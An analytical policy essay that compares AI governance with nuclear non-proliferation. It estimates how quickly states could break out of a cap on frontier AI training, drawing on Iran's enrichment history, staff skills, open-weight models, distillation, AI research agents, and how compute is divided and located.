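Before Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, an analysis for the American think tank NPEC estimated that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon within six weeks of deciding to. The agreement let Iran continue to enrich uranium, but only to 3.67%. Iran could stockpile up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kg of uranium, and for ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type.

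The separative-work formula gives a rough estimate of what these limits achieved. The permitted stock was about a quarter of what Iran would have needed to make a bomb from 3.67% uranium. Iran would have had to start from natural uranium for the rest, leaving about 4,400 units of separative work in total. Each permitted centrifuge did a little under one unit a year, so together they did about 4,300 a year. Breakout would therefore have taken about a year, as the Obama administration also said.

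The agreement with Iran is an example of a rule that left a civilian industry in place and made L(K) several times longer. But the industry was small, and the limits were temporary. Carlson warned that if Iran greatly expanded enrichment after the 15-year limitation period, the whole problem would return. Whitlark and Mehta point out that the agreement left Iran as a latent nuclear state and gave other states, such as Saudi Arabia, a reason to want the same status.

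The nuclear deal's expiry dates turned out not to matter, because Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 although Iran was complying, as *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (Arms Control Association, 2026) recounts. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, which is about 98% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) defines a threshold state as one that has deliberately put itself within roughly three to six months of a nuclear device, and quotes a former US energy secretary and the current secretary of state applying the term to Iran.

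In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium. Iran has declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the IAEA says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In the quarter before the agency's November board meeting, inspectors visited only Bushehr.

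The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time by destroying centrifuges. But they also ended the inspections that would have given other states early warning, so they may have improved L(K) relative to R(K) by less than the damage suggests. Iran rejects blame for the end of inspections. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports the Iranian ambassador's objection that critics are blaming the victim of an attack for the disruption that followed.

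A second war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. After an April ceasefire, a June memorandum gave the United States and Iran until 17 August to settle the nuclear question, but they missed the deadline. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that on 5 December the Iranian foreign minister called the memorandum an available basis for talks, while an Iranian naval commander vowed to break an American blockade. The day before, Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that no direct talks were planned, mainly because Iran was insisting on preconditions.

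Where to draw the line remains unsettled. Washington had earlier demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. In October, Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) described it as unclear whether Vance was retreating from that demand. In November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian state media, described a proposal by Qatar and Pakistan to restore the 3.67% cap on enrichment. No agreement had followed by early December.

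A ban on enrichment would leave Iran with the Bushehr reactor but no permitted centrifuges, so any working centrifuge inspectors found would be a violation. A 3.67% enrichment cap lets Iran keep its centrifuges but forbids some uses of them. Iran gives up less under a cap, but inspectors have to keep checking how the centrifuges are used, and Iran keeps its head start toward a weapon if the inspectors leave. AI negotiators would face a similar choice between limiting who may own large training clusters and limiting what the owners may do with them.

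### The case against the nuclear analogy

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere. Nuclear programmes also need plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent in AI, though chips come closest because a few companies dominate their design and manufacture. But smugglers have already brought advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Trained models are software, so people can copy them indefinitely.

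They add that even a primitive nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technologies that many countries already have.

The point about usefulness is sound, but the strong claim about latency already allows for it. The point about inputs is weaker than it looks. If Kemp is right, suppliers can't reliably keep enriched uranium from a determined state either, because such a state can build its own centrifuges. Non-proliferation has worked as well as it has partly because most governments chose not to seek nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn's objection also applies mainly to denying countries the inputs. It applies less to an agreement that lets countries keep their chips and has inspectors check how they use them.

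Their remark about gradual value is the most relevant to latency. If it is true, a state that slightly exceeds a cap on training gains only a slight advantage, and other states have time to respond. They allow one exception, that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, though in June 2025 they called this idea ambiguous and unproven. Amodei now reports that AI is speeding up its own development, which makes the exception harder to dismiss.

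AI also differs from nuclear technology in a way that favours inspectors. A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year is tiny compared with the commercial enrichment industry, so it is relatively easy to hide. Frontier training runs, by contrast, are among the largest jobs the AI industry does, which makes them harder to hide.

Nuclear power became separable from weapons largely through trade, because a country can buy enriched fuel without owning centrifuges. The comparison does not settle whether a state can have the benefits of AI without training frontier models, which is the sensitive step.

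Estonia already seems to use imported AI without acquiring strategic latency, much as Iran's Bushehr reactor runs on Russian fuel. Imported open-weight models are harder to control, because the supplier can't cut them off. A country whose own companies train models up to a permitted limit looks more like one that enriches uranium to 4%. Its companies have already done some of the work needed to build a forbidden model, but nobody has a formula for how much.

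## What skilled staff and existing models carry over

Much of an AI industry's finished work is held in the skills of its staff and the parameters of its models, which are harder to measure than an enrichment plant's stockpile, which inspectors can weigh. Premise 2, that a frontier programme needs the same inputs as the civilian economy, is only partly true of the staff. It is truer of the models, which are starting to take over some of the staff's work.

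### Serving a model and training one

Most people who work with AI use, adapt or serve models. Engineers who serve a model try to answer many users quickly and cheaply, for example by handling requests in batches or storing parameters at lower precision. Those who adapt a model collect examples of what they want, train it for hours or days, and check that it has improved at the new task without getting worse at the old ones. If the result is bad, they have lost a few days and can try again.

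A frontier pretraining run leaves much less room for error. Before it starts, researchers have to choose the size of the network, the mixture of text and many other settings, mostly by extrapolating from smaller runs. They then have to split one model across thousands of chips and keep them synchronized for weeks while some fail. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours. If the model's error suddenly jumps, somebody has to decide whether to wait, return to a saved copy or change the settings, and a wrong decision can waste weeks of time on a very expensive cluster.

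Few people have made such decisions. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would have governments keep track of them, collected estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People whom one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model on a very large budget | Under 150 | A 2025 interview with David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI laboratory |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Names on six companies' reports, rounded up |
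| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company staff numbers |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site; students of a popular online course |

The figure of 5,000 is a guess based on the six reports, which name 2,708 people in total, from 168 for Kimi K2, by the Chinese company Moonshot, to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Anthropic and xAI publish no usable list, so Scher and colleagues nearly doubled the total. Many people on such lists could not lead a frontier project, and the number critical to one is probably in the hundreds. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* uses a broader definition and puts the relevant population in the thousands or tens of thousands.

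All six reports come from American or Chinese companies. An adopter such as Estonia can have thousands of people who are good with AI but perhaps none who has managed a frontier training run. It could try to hire some, but few people have that experience, and their employers, and probably their governments, would notice them leaving.

A small team can still do a lot. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists 199 authors. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the total as 2.8 million chip-hours, against 31 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1, which performed no better. On 2,048 chips, DeepSeek's total comes to about 57 days. Some people doubt the figure, and it leaves out the experiments that preceded the run. Even so, the gap is wide enough that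 skill probably accounts for a good part of it. An estimate of DeepSeek's prospects based only on its chips, with Meta's run as the benchmark, could have been wrong by a factor of ten.

Some of that skill grew out of ordinary commercial work. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese companies had worked hard on efficiency because they had fewer chips than their American rivals. One of their methods is the mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves computation in both inference and training, so an engineer who learns the method to cut serving costs also learns something about training.

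Much of the rest was public knowledge. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek had developed.

Premise 2 therefore holds for more of the staff than the large difference between serving and training models suggests. But an ordinary civilian industry cannot supply experience with very large training runs, because people get it only by doing them. Under a cap on training, nobody could legally gain that experience, and those who already had it would gradually lose some of their skill.

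### Ideas from small clusters

Under a cap on training runs, many researchers would still have small clusters. If they could keep improving training methods, their country would move closer to a forbidden model without breaking the cap.

Barnett asked how much computing such improvements had needed in the past. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these were based on, and estimated the computation and hardware used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would have been possible with at most eight H100s, and about half with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eight H100s is half of what Scher and colleagues would let people keep outside monitored facilities. Their draft also restricts research, because they assume that methods would otherwise keep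 improving.

Barnett's figures may understate how much innovation depends on hardware. He counted innovations without weighing them, so the half that needed more hardware may have mattered far more than the half that did not. He also counted only the experiments in the original papers, which omit failed attempts and most later tests at full scale. The hardware used to develop new innovations also roughly doubled each year, and if that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers working under a hardware cap would presumably learn to use hardware more efficiently.

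Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did weigh the innovations. Suppose that an old method needs computation C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only C/f(C). Then f(C) is the gain from switching. For many innovations, f is about the same at every scale. For a few, it grows. If the part of a model's error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) under the old method and C^(−b) under the new one, setting the two errors equal gives

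f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b),

where k is a constant. When b is larger than a, the advantage of the new method keeps growing as developers spend more computation.

The most important case is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest standard and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of computation, they estimated that the switch to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

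The other innovation that helped more at larger scale was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. Together, the two account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could trace up to 2023, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The innovations they found to work equally well at every scale together improved efficiency less than tenfold. The large figures are rough, since they extrapolate from models with at most 29 million parameters. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning.

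The history of that rule shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI estimated that a developer with more computation should put most of it into a larger network. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that the network and the training text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well at the scale of OpenAI's experiments, and OpenAI's does clearly worse only in much larger runs, so a researcher with only a small cluster would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

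The transformer is also in Barnett's catalogue, among the entries that needed less compute. Its inventors used one machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the processing power of one H100. Running at 40% of full speed, one H100 could do the arithmetic for all the experiments in their paper in little more than a day.

The two studies are fairly consistent. Small laboratories can find important ideas but often cannot tell which will still be important at scale. *Verifying Restrictions* cites reports from the industry that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly.

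A state that broke out after years of small-scale research would have a long list of promising methods, and would have to spend part of its breakout testing them on a large cluster. This would slow it down if the frontier were still moving. If a pause had frozen the frontier, the state could rely on methods already proven at scale, and its small-scale research would matter much less. This gives a builder an advantage, because its laboratories know those methods, while everyone else knows only the published ones.

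### When models do the research

An AI agent is a model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to do next. If it does this well enough, some of a researcher's skill is in its parameters. A government that has those parameters and enough chips can run thousands of copies of the agent without recruiting anyone or persuading anyone to break a treaty. *Verifying Restrictions* adds that the copies would be considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

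OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often AI agents completed research tasks from the company's staff without help. It groups the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. For tasks of two to four hours, the share completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This was not a controlled test. Staff presumably gave agents tasks they thought suitable, and the task lengths are themselves estimates.

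The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models. This weakens the argument that a shortage of frontier skills will hold a country back, because few civilian engineers have monitored a large training run, while many can write serving code. But monitoring is only part of managing a run, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

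Research also takes judgment about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment separately from coding. The tested model described each experiment in words, a second model wrote and ran the code on one H100, and the tested model then read the report and chose the next experiment. The tested model could use up to 40 hours of chip time on each of eight problems, such as choosing pretraining data. Twenty-four human experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions with the same coding assistant. At least two experts attempted each problem.

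Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models by how efficiently they used chip time. If the best expert on a problem needed 40 hours of chip time to reach some result and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for human attempts. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

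The multiplier directly affects breakout time, because a multiplier of 2 halves the time needed to reach the same result on the same hardware. But it applies only to the experimental part of a breakout, and frontier research is messier than these problems, each of which came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has been doubling only about every fifteen months.

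Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component in them that was new to the literature. The successful submissions mostly combined known methods. The human submissions contained no new components either, so the problems evidently did not call for much invention.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the best tenth of runs and found no new components either. They warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

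*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds that models have trouble proposing new research. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers human researchers published in the same four areas. The agents were better at finding the general directions people were pursuing than at turning them into concrete methods, and overall they fell well short of the human researchers. Matching what people go on to publish is a debatable standard, since a good idea might be one that nobody else has had. People also do not fully agree about research ideas. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's verdicts 77% of the time.

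Together, the tests suggest that current agents are good at tuning and combining known methods, but have not shown that they can invent new ones. Catching up with a frozen frontier mostly requires tuning and combining, but a state that wants to pass the frontier, or catch one that is still moving, probably needs more invention than agents have shown, so it still depends on a few hundred people. This judgment applies to late 2026, and an agreement would have to last much longer than the models' current weaknesses probably will.

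A builder also has the best agents, while an adapter has to rely on open-weight models. Chan testified that the top Chinese models, many of them open-weight, trailed the American frontier by several months or more. If the lag is six months and the three-month doubling holds, the best downloadable model would have a quarter of Opus 5.5's multiplier, or about 0.6. It would need nearly twice as much chip time as a top human expert, but anyone could copy it for free. Singapore's shortage of people who have worked at the frontier therefore protects its neighbours less than it would have a year ago, though Singapore would still need the chips.

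### Models that nobody can recall

An agreement that forbids new training runs above some size would still leave the models from earlier runs in place. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, both well above the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft agreement would allow for a new run. Because both models have open weights, every signatory could build on them even though it would not be allowed to train a new model with that much compute.

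How much time a state saves by downloading R1's weights depends on how many chips it has. With 16,000 H100s at 40% of full speed, repeating R1's training computation would take about a week, so downloading the model saves very little computing time. With 1,000 H100s, it would take nearly four months. Open weights therefore help the countries furthest from the frontier most. They also spare those countries the work of gathering and cleaning the data and finding out what works.

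Enriching uranium to 4% always counts as progress towards 90%, but the computation used to train an AI model usually does not carry over directly to a much larger one, because developers start the larger model from random parameters. The old model can still filter the new model's training text, write practice problems, grade answers and do some of the research. These contributions could be large, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many months they would cut from breakout time.

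Buying access to a foreign model leaves an adopter with much less. Customers usually reach such a model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another company's servers. The supplier can see the requests, limit them, refuse some kinds of work and close the account. Scher and colleagues mention barring countries that stay outside their agreement from using models this way. An adopter cut off like this would keep its software, its staff's experience and any answers it had saved, but it would have no model. Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to have a fallback for this situation.

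The fallback may be easier to get than they suggest, at least for modest needs. Chan reported that most top American models were available only through subscriptions or APIs, while many top Chinese ones were free to download. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads. Airbnb's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A business with a copy on its own servers can keep using the model even if a dispute with the supplier cuts off updates.

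An adopter can thus acquire a working model in a few days, and in this respect it is close to being an adapter. Acquiring the staff takes longer. A host that seized its foreign-run data centres might not get the closed models running there, because a careful supplier would keep the parameters encrypted and could try to erase them before the seizure. Downloading models would give the host a more dependable stock.

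An agreement could still stop developers from releasing new open-weight models. Existing models would then fall well behind the frontier if it kept advancing. If the frontier stopped, the best downloadable models would stay about as far behind it as they were when the agreement was signed, and may even catch up somewhat as users improve them and the cost of a given capability falls. The last few releases before an agreement would therefore have an outsized effect on everyone's residual latency.

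### What distillation transfers

Distillation lets a developer turn bought access to a stronger model into capability that it keeps. The developer writes many questions and tasks, sends them to the stronger model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. If the stronger model is open-weight, the developer can also train its model to match the probabilities that the stronger model gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. Companies that sell access usually withhold most of these probabilities, and they often hide the model's intermediate reasoning as well.

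Distillation transfers habits well, such as how to break up a problem, when to use a tool, or how to lay out a proof. It works less well for abilities that the questions did not draw out, and a small model may be unable to absorb everything a large one can do. The developer also needs a reasonably capable model to train, which it must either pretrain itself or download. Its staff end up with a better model but learn very little about pretraining, so if the supplier closes their accounts, they have not learned how to produce the next one by themselves.

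How much this has helped China is uncertain. According to Chan, Anthropic attributed large-scale distillation campaigns to several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented similar ones. By April, American companies had begun sharing information to prevent more.

At the hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan attributed only part of China's progress to distillation. He accepted that the distillation campaigns were serious, and described how they spread requests over networks of accounts to hide their origin. But he thought distillation could improve a model only so much, and he pointed to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise as real. He said Chinese companies had also kept close through more efficient models, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

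He is probably right that distillation is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all pretrain their own models, which takes skill that distillation can't replace. Distillation may still explain much of what happens in post-training. Nobody outside the companies can easily separate its contribution from that of their own skill, because the finished model contains both.

The answer affects China's latency. If distillation is the main reason Chinese companies stay close to American ones, they depend on American companies to keep advancing and selling access, and a breakout without that access would be slower than China's recent record suggests. If distillation is a minor reason, cutting off access would change little. Other governments estimating L(K) should lean towards assuming that distillation is minor, because overestimating a rival's breakout time is more dangerous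 than underestimating it.

More predictably, distillation helps weaker developers catch up with the permitted level. A student model rarely overtakes its teacher by distillation alone, so copying a permitted model does not by itself produce a forbidden one. If an agreement froze the frontier but left the best existing models on sale, more and more countries could end up with their own models close to the limit, even if they had never trained a large one from scratch. They would still need a large training run to exceed that limit.

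## What commercial computing capacity carries over

A state that wants to exceed a limit on training needs many chips in a suitable arrangement. A thriving AI industry has many chips, but a large share of them are used to answer customers' requests. Premise 2 holds for compute only if those chips can also help make a forbidden model.

### What the chips do

At each step of pretraining, the chips adjust every parameter using one batch of text. Meta's batches for Llama 3.1 reached 16 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, one step that size takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 16,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed finish in about six seconds.

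Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. A common method uses about sixteen bytes per parameter to hold the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs about 6.5 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so training one copy of the model fills at least 81 chips before they store any intermediate results.

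A large run trains many copies of the model at once on different text, and the copies have to combine their corrections after every step. At two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections is 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit office connection would take nearly two hours, and the chips would then compute for only six seconds before the next exchange. Meta's cluster could send it in a fraction of a second because each chip carried only a small part of the set over its own link, which was hundreds of times faster. Chips that share the work of a single layer exchange results even more often, so they usually sit in the same server or rack.

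Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do both. During inference, the chips process the user's whole request at once, much like the first pass of a training step, then produce the answer one token at a time. In a model like Llama 3.1, they must read every parameter from memory for each new token. At one byte each, the parameters fill 405 gigabytes and fit in a single server with eight H100s. The eight chips take about 15 milliseconds to read the parameters but only about a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user.

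Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents therefore understates how much memory speed matters for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for the research group Epoch AI that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while raw compute grew only 2.6 times. Inference demands much less of network links, because servers that answer different customers don't need to exchange data, and little besides text goes in or out.

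Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, which generates attempts at a problem, and training, which adjusts the parameters based on the attempts' scores. After each adjustment, the chips that generate attempts receive the new parameters.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic, but it can take most of the time. If chips run at 5% of full speed when they generate and 30% when they train, generation takes twice as long as training on the same tokens. Its share is higher if the developer discards attempts that were too easy or too hard to be useful. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, similarly estimate training costs by assuming that chips run much more slowly in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because reinforcement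 learning is "inference-heavy".

During a reinforcement learning run, most of a developer's chips may be running inference, just as a chatbot company's chips do. These chips need fast links within each server, but they can be far from the rest of the cluster. A commercial inference site could therefore generate the model's attempts at tasks while a training cluster elsewhere used them to update the model. An inspector who looked only at the chips at the inference site would see ordinary inference, because only the later use of the text is different.

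### What an inference site lacks

An inference site is most likely to fall short at pretraining. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve text efficiently, but it could not usefully join a large training run. They propose imposing this limit deliberately, but a company that builds an inference site cheaply may end up with a similar limit by accident.

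Many companies build inference sites with some of the hardware that training needs. Large models increasingly run on dozens of chips at once, so inference hardware now comes with fast links between chips. Nvidia's GB200 racks, for example, join 72 chips. Owners also like to be able to change a site's use. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has servers that the company designed for both training and inference. An inference site is more likely to lack a fast network between racks, enough chips in one place, and a power supply that can cope when thousands of chips start and stop together. A state could add these, but it would have to find the switches and cables, and anyone on the site could see the work.

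Some of the separation between compute for serving models and compute for research is commercial. Cloud companies such as Microsoft serve other developers' models on their own chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may be unable to move that compute to research because it does not control the chips. A government with authority over both companies could order them to move it.

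A state whose chips are spread over many sites might also try to train one model across them. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, and the sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites but makes training somewhat less efficient. INTELLECT-1, an open project from 2024, used this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In 2026, Covenant-72B reached 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is still only about an eightieth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 two years earlier, and frontier runs have grown a lot since.

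These projects relied on scattered contributors and ordinary internet connections, so they are a poor guide to what a government could do with a few large sites linked by its own fibre. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to improve until many data centres can effectively work as one, and they suggest inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. For now, small, scattered sites connected over the internet add little to a state's ability to pretrain a frontier model, but they are much more useful for generating attempts for reinforcement learning or running AI agents that do research.

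### How companies divide their compute

Even the best-supplied laboratories use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that five of them had about six million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
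| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.65 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

The figures for Google and Meta are partly guesswork, because neither company publishes how much compute its laboratory gets. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation worldwide, so the five laboratories probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller laboratories, companies that serve open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta's recommendation systems, for example, are large transformers trained on thousands of chips. A government could requisition these chips too in an emergency, so an agreement that monitored only the famous laboratories would miss much of the relevant hardware.

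AI laboratories use little of their compute on the final training runs for released models. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on rented compute in 2024. According to Denain and Wu, about $5 billion of this went to research and development, including about $500 million for final training runs. The other $4.5 billion covered experiments, artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released, and other research. The remaining $1.8 billion or so of compute spending went mainly to serving customers, and was more than three times the cost of the final runs.

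Chinese companies show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. MiniMax and Z.ai published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 23% of MiniMax's spending on research compute and 12% of Z.ai's. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation performed, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

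The share of OpenAI's compute spending that goes to serving customers has probably been growing. Its compute bill rose to about $16 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that research accounted for half of it, down from almost three-quarters. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training that year and about $2.7 billion on serving customers. These shares may already be out of date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

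How worrying this is depends on what a state has to do to break out. If it already knows a method that works, it needs only the final training run, and the chips that serve customers could supply several times the necessary computation if the connections between them are good enough. If it has to discover the method, it also needs compute for experiments, which take most of a leading laboratory's research budget. The chips that serve customers would still be useful for this, since many experiments are small and much of the work is inference.

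Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier can skip the experiments. If they can, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges, fits this prediction. Z.ai does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the question.

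### Where the chips are

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) estimates that about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The estimates rely heavily on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is rising, and the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026 in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average, partly because of export controls.

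China does not seem to be short of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect China to have more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds by the end of 2026, compared with 56 in the United States. China's share is more than a fifth of the total they track, about twice its share of AI compute. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14 gigawatts. Such counts are uncertain, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen.

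Huawei's Horinger data center shows the practical effect of the shortage of good chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on the roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which Huawei chips would fill them. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation. Each 910C does about three-quarters of the arithmetic of an H100, and together the chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000.

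In November 2026, Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2. The main constraint is Huawei's output. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the company will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

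China has more than 7% of the latency. At 40% of full speed, Horinger could repeat the computation for Llama 3.1 in about two weeks and pass the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in under nine hours. Huawei's chips might run more slowly than that, because the software for Chinese chips is, according to Epoch AI, bug-prone, unstable and badly documented. Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, but they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost. The gap in size matters most if frontier models keep improving, because a run that takes Colossus 2 one month would take Horinger more than a year, and by then the leader would have more advanced models.

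### Owning, housing and renting

National totals don't show who controls the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for itself. A company can therefore own a cluster that a rival uses to train or serve its models.

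When all the parties are in one country, its government can probably get its way with any of them. Across borders, the three relations give a government very different powers:

| Relation to the chips | What the government can do | What it cannot count on |
|---|---|---|
| Its companies own them and house them at home | Order the owner to change their use, or take them over | New chips, if it depends on foreign suppliers |
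| It houses chips that foreign companies own | Seize the buildings or cut off the power | The owner's software, parts and staff |
| Its companies own chips abroad | Order the owner to change or stop their use | Physical control |
| Its companies rent chips abroad | Use them until the owner or another government objects | Access after a dispute |

China's share of AI computing power is smaller when measured by ownership than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, about half the share that customs records show going to China. The two estimates use different data, and the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips.

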